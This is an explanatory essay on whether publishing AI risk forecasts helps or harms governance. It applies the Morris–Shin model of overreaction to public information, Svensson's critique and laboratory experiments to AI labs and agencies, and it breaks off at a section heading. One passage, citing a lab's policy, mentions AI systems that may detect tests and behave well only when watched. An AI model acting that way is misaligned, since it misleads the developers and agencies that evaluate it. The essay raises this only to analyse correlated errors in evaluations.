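# When publishing more AI risk forecasts makes AI governance less clear

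## Who publishes AI risk forecasts and what they are meant to do

An AI risk forecast is a projection of what AI systems will be able to do, or of how much harm they could cause. AI companies, government agencies and independent research groups all publish them. Some forecasts give a date by which AI will match a human skill. Others give a rating for the risk of a catastrophe, such as "low" or "very low", or an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI development. Publishers generally hope their forecasts will help governments and competing companies make better decisions. That hope is reasonable, but forecasts may not have this effect. Economists have described conditions in which people rely too heavily on a forecast because everyone else can see it too.

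Britain's AI Security Institute is the government body that tests advanced AI models. In late November 2026 its two directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, warned in their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) that on the current course AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. They added that they "remain highly uncertain". The government put the letter online the next day. Burnham quoted its conclusion to a parliamentary committee and called for an agreement among the G-20 countries, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

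Anyone who holds an uncertain projection of dangerous AI capabilities usually has options between publishing it in full and withholding it. One is to delay publication. In 2023, Britain's Government Office for Science wrote a set of scenarios for AI in 2030. Officials used them to test their policies, and the office published them only in April 2025. Another option is to describe several possible futures, as that office did, instead of committing to one number. A third is to publish the conclusion and withhold the evidence, as Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, has done with some of its most sensitive material.

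### The publishers and their readers

Labs, the companies that build the most capable models, know the most about those models. Anthropic publishes a recurring Risk Report, a public assessment of the overall risk from its systems. In the August 2026 edition, it rated the risk from automated research (AI doing the work of AI researchers) as low. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic was also "less confident in this assessment" than before, because its most concrete tests no longer registered gains in ability. Governments see less of any one lab but can compare several. The letter to Burnham is an example of what they publish. Independent forecasters mostly work from public evidence. One of them, the AI Futures Project, forecasts when an AI will be so good at programming that a lab would rather lay off all its human software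 engineers than stop using it. In the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one forecaster's median date for that event (the date it is equally likely to come before or after) moved from late 2029 to mid 2028.

Rival labs are among the closest readers. Ajeya Cotra works at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and their risks. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) reports that researchers at AI companies study each other's papers and risk reports for practical methods, because sharing details privately with a competitor is socially and legally difficult. A lab that reads about a rival's dangerous new capability might copy the rival's safeguards, but it might also decide that it is falling behind and speed up.

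Officials and legislators can write rules, demand documents or wait. *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026) says that policymakers need "reliable, factual information about what we have actually observed". Investors read the same documents for other reasons, and the same finding may worry an official and encourage a shareholder to buy. The investment platform Webull carried one such finding from Anthropic's August report, that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast.

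The public can press governments to act but can do little to check the forecast. *AI Warnings Demand Public Control* (Teige, 2026) calls for enforceable safeguards, citing a later AI Futures Project forecast, and discusses how ordinary people can judge between competing experts.

### Forecasts, targets and commitments

Suppose a dinner guest writes, "I expect to get there around seven." That is a forecast, a statement of what the guest thinks will happen. "I'm aiming for seven" is a target, a statement of what the guest is trying to do, without a promise. "I will be there at seven, so start cooking" is a commitment. If the guest turns up at eight, the forecast was wrong, the target was missed, or the commitment was broken, and the host has a clear right to be annoyed only in the last case.

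AI publishers issue forecasts, targets and commitments, often in the same document. The directors' warning to Burnham is a forecast. Burnham's wish to secure a G-20 agreement during Britain's presidency of the group in 2027 is a target. System cards, the reports that labs publish with new models to describe their abilities and safety test results, can contain commitments. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic stated that it had committed to writing a report on the risk of sabotage for every future frontier model more capable than Opus 4.5. It then published one for Opus 4.6, and if it hadn't, anyone could have pointed out that it had broken its commitment.

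Many statements are harder to sort. Anthropic wrote in August that it did "not currently have plans" to release a stronger system, known as Model 2, outside the company. Strictly, that describes only its intention at the time, and Anthropic could have changed its mind a week later without breaking its word. A rival lab planning around the sentence might easily have taken it to mean more than that. Central banks had the same trouble with forward guidance, their public statements about likely future interest rates. Labs' safety frameworks, which set out their policies on severe risks, also mix the three kinds.

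### Public signals, private signals and precision

Economists call any piece of evidence about an unknown quantity a signal. For example, stallholders at an open-air market must decide at dawn whether to set up. The sky each one sees from the window is a private signal, because nobody else has it. The weather forecast on local radio is a public signal, because everyone hears it and knows that the others hear it too. This shared knowledge matters because customers stay away from a market with few stalls. A stallholder who sees blue sky may still stay home after a forecast of rain because they expect the others to stay home.

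A lab's unpublished test results are a private signal. Publishing them informs people who lacked them and also changes what people know about each other's information. The AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* explains that it had tested over 30 leading models since November 2023 and had mostly shared the results within government and with AI companies. The institute issued its first public overview in December 2025. An official who already knew every number in that overview still learned that labs and other governments were now looking at the same numbers.

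Signals also differ in how noisy they are. If the truth is θ and the signal is x = θ + ε, where ε is a random error with variance σ², then the signal's precision is 1/σ². Suppose one bathroom scale has a typical error (standard deviation) of one kilogram and another has a typical error of two. Their precisions are 1 and ¼, so the second scale's reading should count a quarter as much as the first's. If the first scale shows 70 kilograms and the second shows 75, the best combined estimate, for someone with no other information, is (1 × 70 + ¼ × 75) ÷ 1¼, or 71 kilograms.

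AI risk forecasts are noisy measurements. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic in 2026 measuring how far AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on a combined benchmark had climbed nearly twice as fast since October 2025 as before. The central estimate was a factor of 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Such an interval spans about four standard deviations, so the standard deviation is near 0.33 and the precision (the inverse of the variance) is near 9, though this is rough because the interval is lopsided. METR also judged more broadly that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but would not have been surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or near 3. Treated as a 95% interval, that range gives a precision of only about 5. When METR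 included models from all developers in the benchmark analysis, the estimate fell to 1.4.

Forecasters can become more or less confident in a forecast while barely changing it, and readers who look only at the forecast will miss this. In its second-quarter update for 2026, the AI Futures Project barely changed its dates but reported more confidence in them because of better modelling and evidence. Anthropic's August rating for automated research stayed at "low", but the company became less confident in it.

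A precise forecast can still be biased. A scale that always reads two kilograms too low can be very precise, and a forecaster can likewise lean consistently towards reassurance or alarm in a way that no confidence interval will reveal.

### The case for publishing

People who have to adjust to one another need some facts in common. Cotra argues that the AI industry lacks even a shared picture of what companies currently do to keep control of their systems, and that nobody can write sensible standards without one. In the factsheet for its 2025 overview, the UK government (2025) gave similar reasons for the report, citing transparency, public understanding and trust.

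Publishing a forecast also commits the publisher to a position that outsiders can challenge. In February 2026 Anthropic argued in a Risk Report that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. METR (2026) reviewed the argument and concluded that the report did not adequately support it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covered the August edition, agreed that the risk had been low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. Ordinary readers could not have reached that verdict alone, since METR had also seen a private version of the report.

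Forecasts are also meant to give people time to prepare. In June 2026, Anthropic wanted AI labs, including itself, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown in case models begin to build their own successors (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement*). Labs can't prepare for a joint slowdown if they keep their reasons for it to themselves. The argument for publishing is weaker for other kinds of preparation. British officials worked with their 2030 scenarios well before anyone outside government could read them, so sharing forecasts privately can be enough when only the people who receive them need to act.

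### The case against

News reports of an uncertain estimate can leave out the uncertainty. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) carried a summary of an Associated Press story on METR's findings that described Anthropic's development as moving "around twice as quickly as it was a year ago". The summary gave no range and replaced METR's baseline, March 2024 to October 2025, with "a year ago". Someone who read only that line would give the figure far more weight than METR did.

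Published detail can also help competitors. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". In an earlier pilot report, Anthropic (2025) had justified its redactions by the risk of misuse and commercial sensitivity. In *Total research transparency would be nice*, Cotra (2026) favors far more openness but accepts that making all AI research public would destroy enormously valuable trade secrets and much of the United States' lead over China.

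Redaction eases this problem but creates another, because the public gets a conclusion to react to and little means of judging how reliable it is.

A publisher that expects a reaction to its forecast has a reason to slant the estimate. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report. The public version said research had sped up, but "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but it called a speedup of more than two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public wording was true to Anthropic's central estimate, so the comparison does not prove that the company slanted anything, but it does show how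 much a choice of words can hide when an estimate is close to a round figure.

A lab may want to reassure regulators that its progress is slow, but it may also want to convince shareholders that it is fast. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) discusses the acceleration estimates alongside Anthropic's coming stock offering, for which the company sought a valuation of $1.4 trillion. It also describes METR's report as commissioned by Anthropic. METR says it took no payment, though Anthropic provided free use of its models for the work. The suspicion that Anthropic paid for the report may still make sceptical readers trust it less.

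Finally, revising a forecast can make readers trust its publisher less. In early 2026, when the AI Futures Project moved its forecast dates earlier, it reminded readers that it had promised to update in both directions. Forecasters should revise their forecasts when new evidence comes in, but a reader who took the old date as something like a commitment will see the revision as a failure, and may discount the next date however strong the evidence for it.

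### Three tests of clarity

Publishing a forecast makes AI governance clearer, and not just easier to read about, to the extent that it passes three tests. Each test compares the outcome with what would have happened if the forecast had not been published.

One test of a forecast is whether it moves readers' estimates closer to the truth. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's report led many people to expect powerful AI sooner, and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Readers with expectations like Greenblatt's who moved to "about two" became better informed if the true figure is 1.9, but worse informed if it is 1.3, the bottom of METR's range. With AI, the truth often becomes known late, so this test can remain unresolved for years.

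**Do labs and regulators act compatibly?** Different actions can be compatible, as when one lab pauses while another shares its safety methods. Responses fail this test when they defeat each other. According to Axios, in August 2026 OpenAI was slowing the release of a model because it could not rule out that the model had critical hacking abilities, while Anthropic kept Model 2 for its own use without committing to an internal pause. One analyst told Axios that Anthropic would most likely reach human-level AI first as a result. If so, OpenAI's caution would mainly have given Anthropic the lead.

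**Credibility** is whether readers will believe the publisher next time. It depends on how earlier statements turned out and on what kind of statements readers took them to be. It also depends on the publisher's motive, as Salvaggio's remarks about the stock offering suggest.

A forecast's accuracy does not determine whether its effects are good. An accurate warning that a dangerous capability is close may start a race to reach it. A false alarm may lead every lab to adopt the same sensible safeguard, but people may then ignore the publisher's next warning, even if it is correct.

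## The Morris–Shin model of overreaction to public information

People can act less well after reading an unbiased forecast, even if they understand it perfectly. The economists Morris and Shin give the standard demonstration in *Social Value of Public Information* (2002). The readers in their model know exactly how noisy the forecast is and make no errors of reasoning. But each reader also wants to choose an action close to what the others choose, and a forecast that everyone has seen is an unusually good guide to what the others will do.

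Australia acted on this worry before Morris and Shin modeled it. They mention that the country switched from monthly to quarterly trade figures out of concern that noise in the monthly numbers was making market prices too volatile.

### Payoffs and signals

Imagine a large number of shopkeepers, each deciding how much to raise prices next year. Call shopkeeper i's choice a_i, and call the increase that costs will actually justify θ. Nobody knows θ yet. Morris and Shin give each person this payoff:

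u_i = −(1−r)(a_i − θ)² − r(L_i − L̄)

The first part is a penalty for being wrong, which grows with the square of the error. In the second part, L_i is the average squared distance between shopkeeper i's choice and everyone else's, and L̄ is the average of L_i over all shopkeepers, so this part is a penalty for being further from other people's choices than the average shopkeeper is. The number r, between 0 and 1, is the strength of the coordination motive, which is the wish to match others' choices, separate from the wish to be right. At r = 0 the shopkeeper cares only about matching θ, and near r = 1 she cares almost only about matching the other shopkeepers.

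Subtracting L̄ makes the matching game zero-sum. Whatever one shopkeeper gains by standing closer to the crowd, others lose, so these terms cancel when Morris and Shin add up everyone's payoffs. Welfare is then the average of −(a_i − θ)², which depends only on how accurate people are. The whole result depends on this assumption that agreement has no social value of its own.

Each shopkeeper sees a published forecast, y = θ + η, and a private signal, x_i = θ + ε_i, such as quotes from her own suppliers. The forecast error η has precision α, and each private error ε_i has precision β. All the errors are independent.

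### Why careful readers overweight the forecast

Setting the derivative of the payoff to zero gives the shopkeeper's best choice:

a_i = (1−r) × (her estimate of θ) + r × (her estimate of the average choice)

Her estimate of θ follows the same rule as combining two bathroom scales: (αy + βx_i)/(α + β). To estimate the average choice, she has to think about how the others use their evidence. Suppose they all put weight k on their private signals and 1−k on the forecast. Private errors cancel out over a large crowd, so the average choice is kθ + (1−k)y. If she puts that into her best choice, the weight on her own private signal comes to β(1−r+rk)/(α+β). Since everyone is in the same position, this weight must itself equal k, and solving for k gives β(1−r)/[α + β(1−r)]. The equilibrium choice is therefore

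a_i = [αy + β(1−r)x_i] / [α + β(1−r)]

Morris and Shin also argue that no other equilibrium exists. The equilibrium action differs from the shopkeeper's honest estimate of θ only in the factor (1−r) multiplying β. At r = 3/4, people act as if their private evidence were a quarter as precise as they know it to be.

Suppose the forecast is 7% and one shopkeeper's private signal is 4%, both are equally precise, and r = 3/4. Her own estimate of θ is 5.5%. She knows the others have also read the forecast, so she expects their estimates to average 6.25%. She expects their guesses about each other's estimates to average 6.625%, and each further round of guessing is closer to 7%, because the forecast is the only evidence they all share. Her best choice is a weighted average of all these estimates, which is 6.4%. She still expects costs to rise by 5.5%, but if she alone chose that number, she would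 expect a lower payoff.

### A worked example

Substituting the equilibrium choice into the welfare measure gives

V(α) = −[α + β(1−r)²] / [α + β(1−r)]²

With r still at 3/4 and β = 1, the table shows what happens as the published forecast becomes more precise. The last column shows, for comparison, what would happen if people agreed to weight each signal only by its precision.

| Precision of the forecast (α) | Weight it merits | Weight it gets | Welfare | Welfare at the merited weight |
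|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no forecast) | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| 1/8 | 1/9 | 1/3 | −1.33 | −0.89 |
| 1/2 | 1/3 | 2/3 | −1 | −0.67 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 4/5 | −0.68 | −0.50 |

At α = 1/8, the forecast's error has a variance of 8. Each shopkeeper gives the forecast a weight of 1/3, so its error adds 8/9 to the expected squared distance between her action and θ. Her private error adds another 4/9, for a total of 1.33, compared with 1 if there were no forecast. The forecast therefore moves actions further from θ on average, even though it improves every shopkeeper's estimate of θ, reducing the variance of her error from 1 to 8/9.

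The same formula gives the effect, within the model, of publishing more forecasts. Suppose several forecasters each publish a signal of precision 1/8 and their errors are independent, so their precisions add. Welfare is −1 with no forecast, −1.33 with one, −1.25 with two, −1.12 with three and −1 again with four. Readers are better off than with no forecast only if there are at least five. If the forecasters all work from the same data, their errors are not independent, and five forecasts may give little more information than one.

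Morris and Shin also conclude that a publisher whose precision has an upper limit should either publish as precisely as it can or publish nothing. In the example, blurring a forecast that could have had precision 1 to precision 1/8 lowers readers' welfare from −0.68 to −1.33. More precise private information, by contrast, always raises welfare in this model.

### How noisy the forecast has to be

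Readers took the 2002 result as a reason for central banks to say less. *The Economist* ran an article on it headed "It's not always good to talk". The Princeton economist Lars Svensson thought the result supported the opposite conclusion. In *Social Value of Public Information* (2006), a comment with the same title as the original paper, he kept the model unchanged and examined which values of α, β and r produce the harm.

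More precision lowers welfare only when

α/β < (2r−1)(1−r)

If r is 1/2 or less, the right-hand side is zero or negative and the harm never occurs. The right-hand side peaks at 1/8, when r = 3/4. So even in the worst case, a slight improvement in a forecast does harm only if the forecast's error variance is more than eight times that of a typical reader's private signal. At r = 5/8 or r = 7/8, the error variance must be more than 10⅔ times as large. Svensson considered this very unlikely for a central bank, which spends far more on collecting and analysing economic data than any private agent does. He also cited evidence from Christina and David Romer that the US Federal Reserve's forecasts were more accurate than private ones.

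Svensson also compared publishing a forecast with publishing nothing. Welfare is the same in both cases when α = β(2r−1), which is always below β. A forecast at least as precise as the typical reader's private information is therefore always better than no forecast. Svensson noted that a complete absence of public information is hypothetical, because some always exists.

In their reply, *Social Value of Public Information* (2006), Morris, Shin and Tong accepted Svensson's conclusions but pointed out that the hurdle β(2r−1) can be quite high. At r = 3/4, a forecast needs half the precision of private information to be better than no forecast, and at r = 0.95 it needs nine-tenths. The hurdle matters when deciding whether to publish a first forecast. When there are already plenty of forecasts and the decision is whether to make them slightly more precise, Svensson's figure of one-eighth is the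 better guide.

The reply also relaxed the 2002 model's assumption that people's errors are independent of one another. People often share a mistake, for instance when they accept a flawed conventional wisdom. In the new example, two agents with r = 1/2 each receive a private signal that contains half of a common error z. The central bank can collect one reading of θ contaminated by ω times z and another with an independent error. It can publish the best combination of the two readings or only the second.

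At ω = 1 the combined signal is twice as precise as the independent reading alone, but it yields lower welfare (−0.389 against −0.347). The agents' private signals already contain z, and the more precise disclosure exposes them to more of it. Svensson, who had seen the example, thought ω = 1/2 was more sensible, because a bank that only gathered and averaged private signals would end up with that much of the shared error. At ω = 1/2 the combined signal yields welfare of −0.2, much better than the independent reading, and the agents are right to ignore their private signals altogether. By the formula in the reply, the combined signal is better only when ω is below about 0.8. Morris and colleagues left the right value of ω open to debate. They also worried that a bank that shapes market expectations learns less from market prices.

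The analysis so far treats private information as fixed. Morris and Shin suspected that if gathering it costs money, people who rely on a public forecast will gather less. *Impacts of Public Information on Flexible Information Acquisition* (2022) finds that if people choose how much to learn, more public information can lower welfare even when r is below 1/2, which makes Svensson's argument less reassuring. By contrast, *Optimal and Robust Disclosure of Public Information* (2022) finds that full disclosure is still the best policy in this kind of game. It also finds that more precise public information always raises welfare in the worst case, so a publisher who judges policies by their worst outcomes should prefer more precision.

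### When agreement is worth something

Svensson disputed the size of the model's parameters, but a more basic objection concerns how much coordination is socially desirable. Angeletos and Pavan (2007), in *Efficient Use of Information and Social Value of Information*, study a broad family of games that includes the Morris–Shin model. They compare people's motive to coordinate, r, with the socially optimal motive, r*. In the Morris–Shin model, r* is zero because matching is a zero-sum contest, so people with any r above zero care too much about matching each other.

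Suppose that agreement is worth something after all. In the simpler games of this family, the social loss is proportional to

(1−r*) × w²/α + (1−w)²/β

where w is the weight people put on the public signal. The first term comes from the forecast's error, which everyone shares, and the second from the scatter of people's choices around the average. A higher r* means that society minds shared error less, relative to scatter. Go back to the bad case in the table, with r = 3/4, β = 1, α = 1/8 and w = 1/3. With r* = 0 the loss is 1.33, as before. With r* = 3/4 it is only 0.67, against 1 with no forecast. The people, their evidence and their choices are identical in the two cases, but the forecast does harm in one and good in the other. It breaks even at r* = 3/8.

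Angeletos and Pavan give an example in which agreement is valuable. Investors put money into a new sector, and each one's return rises with the total invested. In this economy r* is twice r, so investors coordinate too little. Angeletos and Pavan show that more precise public information always raises welfare here, even though it makes investment swing more with the forecast's errors. More generally, they show that public information cannot reduce welfare when r* is at least as large as r and r is not negative, as long as people would make the socially best choices if they knew everything.

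Observing people's behaviour cannot reveal r*. In *More on Social Value of Information*, a set of lecture slides on the paper, Bassetto (2024) stresses that different models can imply the same private behaviour but contain different externalities (effects on others that a person ignores when choosing). An observer who measured exactly how people respond to one another would learn r, but not whether their agreement helps anyone else.

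In a worse case, people would choose badly even if they knew everything. Angeletos and Pavan give the example of an investment whose private return is θ₁ + θ₂, where a share λ of θ₂ comes at other people's expense. If the cost is half the square of the amount invested, an investor who estimates θ₂ at m invests m more, and society's expected gain from this is (1−λ)m² − ½m², or (½−λ)m². Better information about θ₂ makes m vary more, which raises the average of m². If λ exceeds one half, society is therefore worse off, whether the information is public or private. Better information about θ₁ always helps, because θ₁ doesn't come at other people's expense.

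### Labs and agencies as the players

In the AI version of the model, each player is a lab or a government agency that chooses a level of precaution. It might decide how long to test an AI system before release, how strictly to guard it, or whether to pause. The variable θ is the level of precaution the danger warrants, x is a lab's unpublished test results, and y is a published risk forecast.

Labs seem to have a coordination motive. Anthropic's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), sets out recommendations for the whole industry but says Anthropic "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Some of its conditional commitments aim to keep Anthropic in line with the recommendations when it can be confident that other relevant developers are following them too. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says the company may adjust its requirements if another developer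 releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though it would first confirm that the risk landscape had changed and publicly acknowledge the adjustment. Both companies tie their precautions to what rivals do, which suggests that r is above zero.

Nobody appears to have measured r among AI labs. If labs gather the same private evidence whatever others publish, a more precise forecast can do harm only when r exceeds one half, meaning that a lab cares more about matching its rivals than about getting its own precautions right. Policy documents can't settle whether r is that high, because they don't show how much a lab would loosen its safeguards in response to a lax rival. Even a measured r would help only if labs behave as the model predicts, which experiments would need to test.

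The sign of the coordination motive is also open to question. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models firms deciding when to deploy an AI system that may be unsafe. An advantage to moving first can set off a race to the bottom, but firms may also wait so that a rival does the risky experimenting for them. One firm's haste then makes another more patient, so precaution is a strategic substitute, meaning that a firm benefits more from taking it when others take less. Morris and Shin also analyzed this case. People who want to differ from others rely too heavily on their private signals, so the danger of overreacting to a published forecast goes away.

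No one seems to have applied the Morris–Shin model directly to AI risk forecasts. The closest work is on races between AI labs. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates the effects of publishing capability findings, publishing safety findings and enforcing safety work. If every lab immediately published all its capability findings, each discovery would advance all the labs equally, and none could gain a lead by hurrying. Any research that a lab kept private would give it a reason to speed up again. This result is about sharing discoveries, though, and rivals can learn from a forecast that a capability is near without gaining the means to build it.

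There is a good case that agreement among labs has social value. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others moved ahead without strong safeguards, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. On that view, differences in how cautious labs are can be harmful, and r* is well above zero. Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, a political scientist who models AI races, similarly says in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that common rules can relieve firms of the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep pace with rivals. A credible published forecast might have a similar but smaller effect by giving labs a shared reason to be careful.

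But variation in labs' choices can also help. If every lab relaxes because of the same falsely reassuring forecast, no careful lab is left to notice the problem. Morris and Shin consider a version of their model in which a policymaker cares only about the average choice. Private errors then largely cancel out, but an error in the forecast shifts every choice in the same direction, so overweighting the forecast does even more harm than in the original model. They call the example simplistic because private errors with a common source would not cancel out as fully.

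The value of a public forecast depends on the type of game the labs are playing. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a test of how AI models choose in strategic dilemmas, treats the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt and capability races as a prisoner's dilemma. In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a hare alone, so each wants to do whatever the other does. Agreement has value in this game, but there are two equilibria, one where both hunt the stag and one where both hunt hares, whereas the Morris–Shin model has only one. Angeletos and Pavan exclude games with several equilibria from their results and warn that the value of information may then depend on which equilibrium people pick. A forecast could do far more good than its precision suggests if it convinced every lab that the others were about to become careful, and far more damage if it convinced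 them of the opposite.

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. A lab in that position doesn't need to guess what its rivals will do, so its r is close to zero and the Morris–Shin effect disappears. The labs still race because their incentives favour it, and better information would not fix that problem. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) describes conditions under which two profit-maximising firms starting level with the state of safety research race forever. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that in a large enough market, firms race towards human-level AI even though reaching it has negative expected value for them.

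If AI is like that, a forecast's subject matters as much as its precision. News that a lucrative capability is close raises labs' private return to racing. If much of that return comes at the expense of rivals and the public, the news resembles information about θ₂, and greater accuracy could make things worse. But if labs respond to news of danger, though less strongly than society would like, Angeletos and Pavan's analysis implies that less noise in that news brings them closer to the right level of precaution. Many AI forecasts contain both kinds of news.

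Labs also differ in how closely they watch one another. *Network Heterogeneity and Value of Information* (2025) places the game on a network, where people care about matching only those they are connected to. Members of a tightly connected core mostly try to match one another, so they rely heavily on the public signal and their actions move further from the truth. A regulator who does not know the shape of the network may choose a disclosure policy that backfires. A handful of leading labs that watch each other constantly are much like such a core, so a published forecast might distort their decisions more than those of a smaller developer.

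### Whether the publisher is well informed

Svensson's defence of transparency assumed that the central bank knows at least about as much as its readers. Publishers of AI forecasts vary more than central banks in how much they know relative to their readers.

Independent forecasters are the hardest case, because a leading lab can test models that they have never seen. A lab's private signal about what the next model will be able to do could easily be eight times as precise as an outsider's forecast, but the same forecast may be much better than anything a legislator has. The Morris–Shin model gives everyone the same β, the precision of their private information, which isn't true of readers of AI forecasts. The labs that know most have the least to learn from an outsider, but they may still give the forecast too much weight if they want to match each other.

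The most dramatic forecasts are almost certainly imprecise. AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that such estimates have no reference class, meaning a set of similar past cases like those an insurer uses to work out the chance of a car accident. But the same argument applies to labs' private estimates. The condition for harm depends on the ratio α/β, so if nobody has good private evidence about the probability of human extinction, a poor public estimate is not necessarily eight times less precise than the private ones. The public estimate could still be badly biased, but the model assumes it isn't.

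An outsider with inside access can give a much more precise estimate. METR's broad judgement of Anthropic's speedup, for example, had a precision of roughly 5. At r = 3/4, publishing that estimate would be worse than publishing nothing only if readers' private estimates had a precision above 10, or a standard deviation below about 0.32. Making METR's estimate slightly more precise would do harm only if readers' standard deviation were below about 0.16. Few readers outside Anthropic can have known the company's speedup that well, so if METR's figure misled people, the Morris–Shin effect is an unlikely reason.

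A lab that publishes a forecast about its own models probably has more precise evidence than anyone else, but its readers may not see that evidence. Anthropic shares its unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees, and its policy defines a "significantly redacted" report as one whose public readers could not meaningfully judge whether they agree with its conclusions. Such redaction makes the information readers receive less precise, and in the worked example an imprecise forecast was worse than either a precise one or none. The Morris–Shin model leaves out a lab's reasons for redacting, which may be very good.

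Each lab knows less about the rest of the industry than about its own models. Anthropic says that in many cases it will lack the information to tell whether its competitor-related commitments apply. If the right level of precaution depends on what all the leading systems can do, each lab's private signal is weaker than we would expect from its knowledge of its own models. That raises α/β and strengthens the case for publishing.

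A government body that tests models from many labs most resembles Svensson's central bank. If five labs held equally precise signals with independent errors and an agency could average them, the average would be five times as precise as any one lab's signal, far above every threshold below which publishing it could do harm. But the errors are unlikely to be independent. Anthropic warns in its policy that AI systems may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate testing. A model that behaves well whenever it notices a test would mislead its developer and the agency in the same direction, which is the shared error z in the correlated-signals example. Publishing the agency's best estimate would then help if the estimate contained about as much of that error as the labs' own signals, and could hurt if it contained much more.

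An agency can also publish to fewer people. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share with an International* (2025) considers what the British and American AI safety institutes should share with their counterparts abroad, and places risk estimates and capability forecasts in a "gray area". A malicious actor who obtained an estimate of a specific misuse risk could have a reason to seek access to the model. Economic theory also offers some support for limited circulation. Svensson mentions work by Camille Cornand and Frank Heinemann showing that, under certain conditions, more precise public information raises welfare when not everyone receives it. The AI Security Institute's earlier practice of sharing most results only with officials and companies was closer to that arrangement than its public overviews are.

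*Optimal and Robust Disclosure of Public Information* cites a 2011 result by James and Lawler that more public information necessarily lowers welfare in this kind of game when the policymaker can also influence people's payoffs directly. A regulator that can fine labs or order safeguards has this kind of influence, unlike an institute that can only test and report. The regulator may do better to use its evidence to set rules than to publish it and leave labs to guess how the others will react.

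## Laboratory experiments on public and private information

In the Morris–Shin equilibrium, people reason about each other's expectations without end, but real people may stop much sooner. Economists have tested this by having students play a simplified version of the game and measuring how much weight they give to public and private information.

### Pairs of students in Strasbourg

Cornand and Heinemann (2010), in *Measuring Agents' Reaction to Private and Public Information in Games with Strategic Complementarities*, recruited 288 people, mostly students. In each round a computer paired them at random and drew a hidden number θ between 50 and 450. Both players in a pair saw the same public hint about θ, and each also saw a private one. Every hint lay within 10 of θ, with all values equally likely, so each hint merited a weight of one half. Each player then chose a number. At r = 1/2,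 player i's payoff in points was

200 − (a_i − θ)² − (a_i − a_j)²

where a_j is the partner's choice. Other rounds changed the balance between the two penalties. At r = 0 only the distance from θ counted, and at r = 1 only the distance from the partner. Players earned between €16 and €31 for about 90 minutes.

When the public and private hints are equally precise, the equilibrium weight on the public hint is 1/(2−r). The published experiment added six sessions at r = 3/4. *Limited higher order beliefs and the welfare effects of public information* (Cornand and Heinemann, 2015) lists the average weights from the later rounds, which the table converts to weights on the public hint.

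| Coordination motive (r) | Weight predicted | Weight observed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| 1/4 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| 1/2 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| 3/4 | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.76 |

People overreacted to the public hint, but only about a third to a half as much as the theory predicts. At r = 1/4, their behaviour was not reliably different from behaviour with no coordination motive. Practice brought behaviour closer to the theory's prediction only at r = 1.

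The oddest results came from the r = 1 rounds, where the hidden number did not affect anyone's pay and a pair could score full marks by both typing in the public hint. Players still gave their private hints about a quarter of the weight. Pairs who saw only the public hint averaged 92 points out of 100, while pairs in other sessions who saw both hints at a similar stage averaged 77. Players who came to the same game after practising the others did better, averaging about 88.

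### How far people think about each other

Cornand and Heinemann attribute the low weights to limited depth of reasoning. A level-1 player chooses her best estimate of θ and ignores the other players. A level-2 player assumes that everyone else is at level 1 and chooses her best response. A level-3 player responds to level 2 in the same way, and so on. If the others put weight w on the public hint, the best response is to put weight ½ + ½rw on it. At r = 3/4, the first three levels use weights of 0.50, 0.69 and 0.76, and higher levels approach the equilibrium weight of 0.80.

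The shopkeeper with a forecast of 7% and a private signal of 4% would raise prices by 5.5% at level 1, about 6.1% at level 2, and 6.4% in equilibrium. If she used the students' average weight, she would raise them by 6.0%. Average weights in the experiment mostly fell between levels 1 and 2 at r = 1/4 and r = 1/2, and clustered around level 2 at r = 3/4.

People may also misjudge what others believe. In some rounds, players guessed their partner's estimate of θ. A player's best guess of her partner's private hint is her own estimate of θ, which already gives the public hint a weight of 1/2, so her best guess of her partner's estimate gives the public hint a weight of 3/4. Players who faced this question before any coordination game gave it a weight of only 0.57. In the published version of the paper, Cornand and Heinemann (2013) conclude that players underestimate how much a public hint reveals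 about other players' beliefs. Their earlier calculations suggest that this mistake is too small to explain the low weights by itself.

### Whether shallow reasoning prevents the harm

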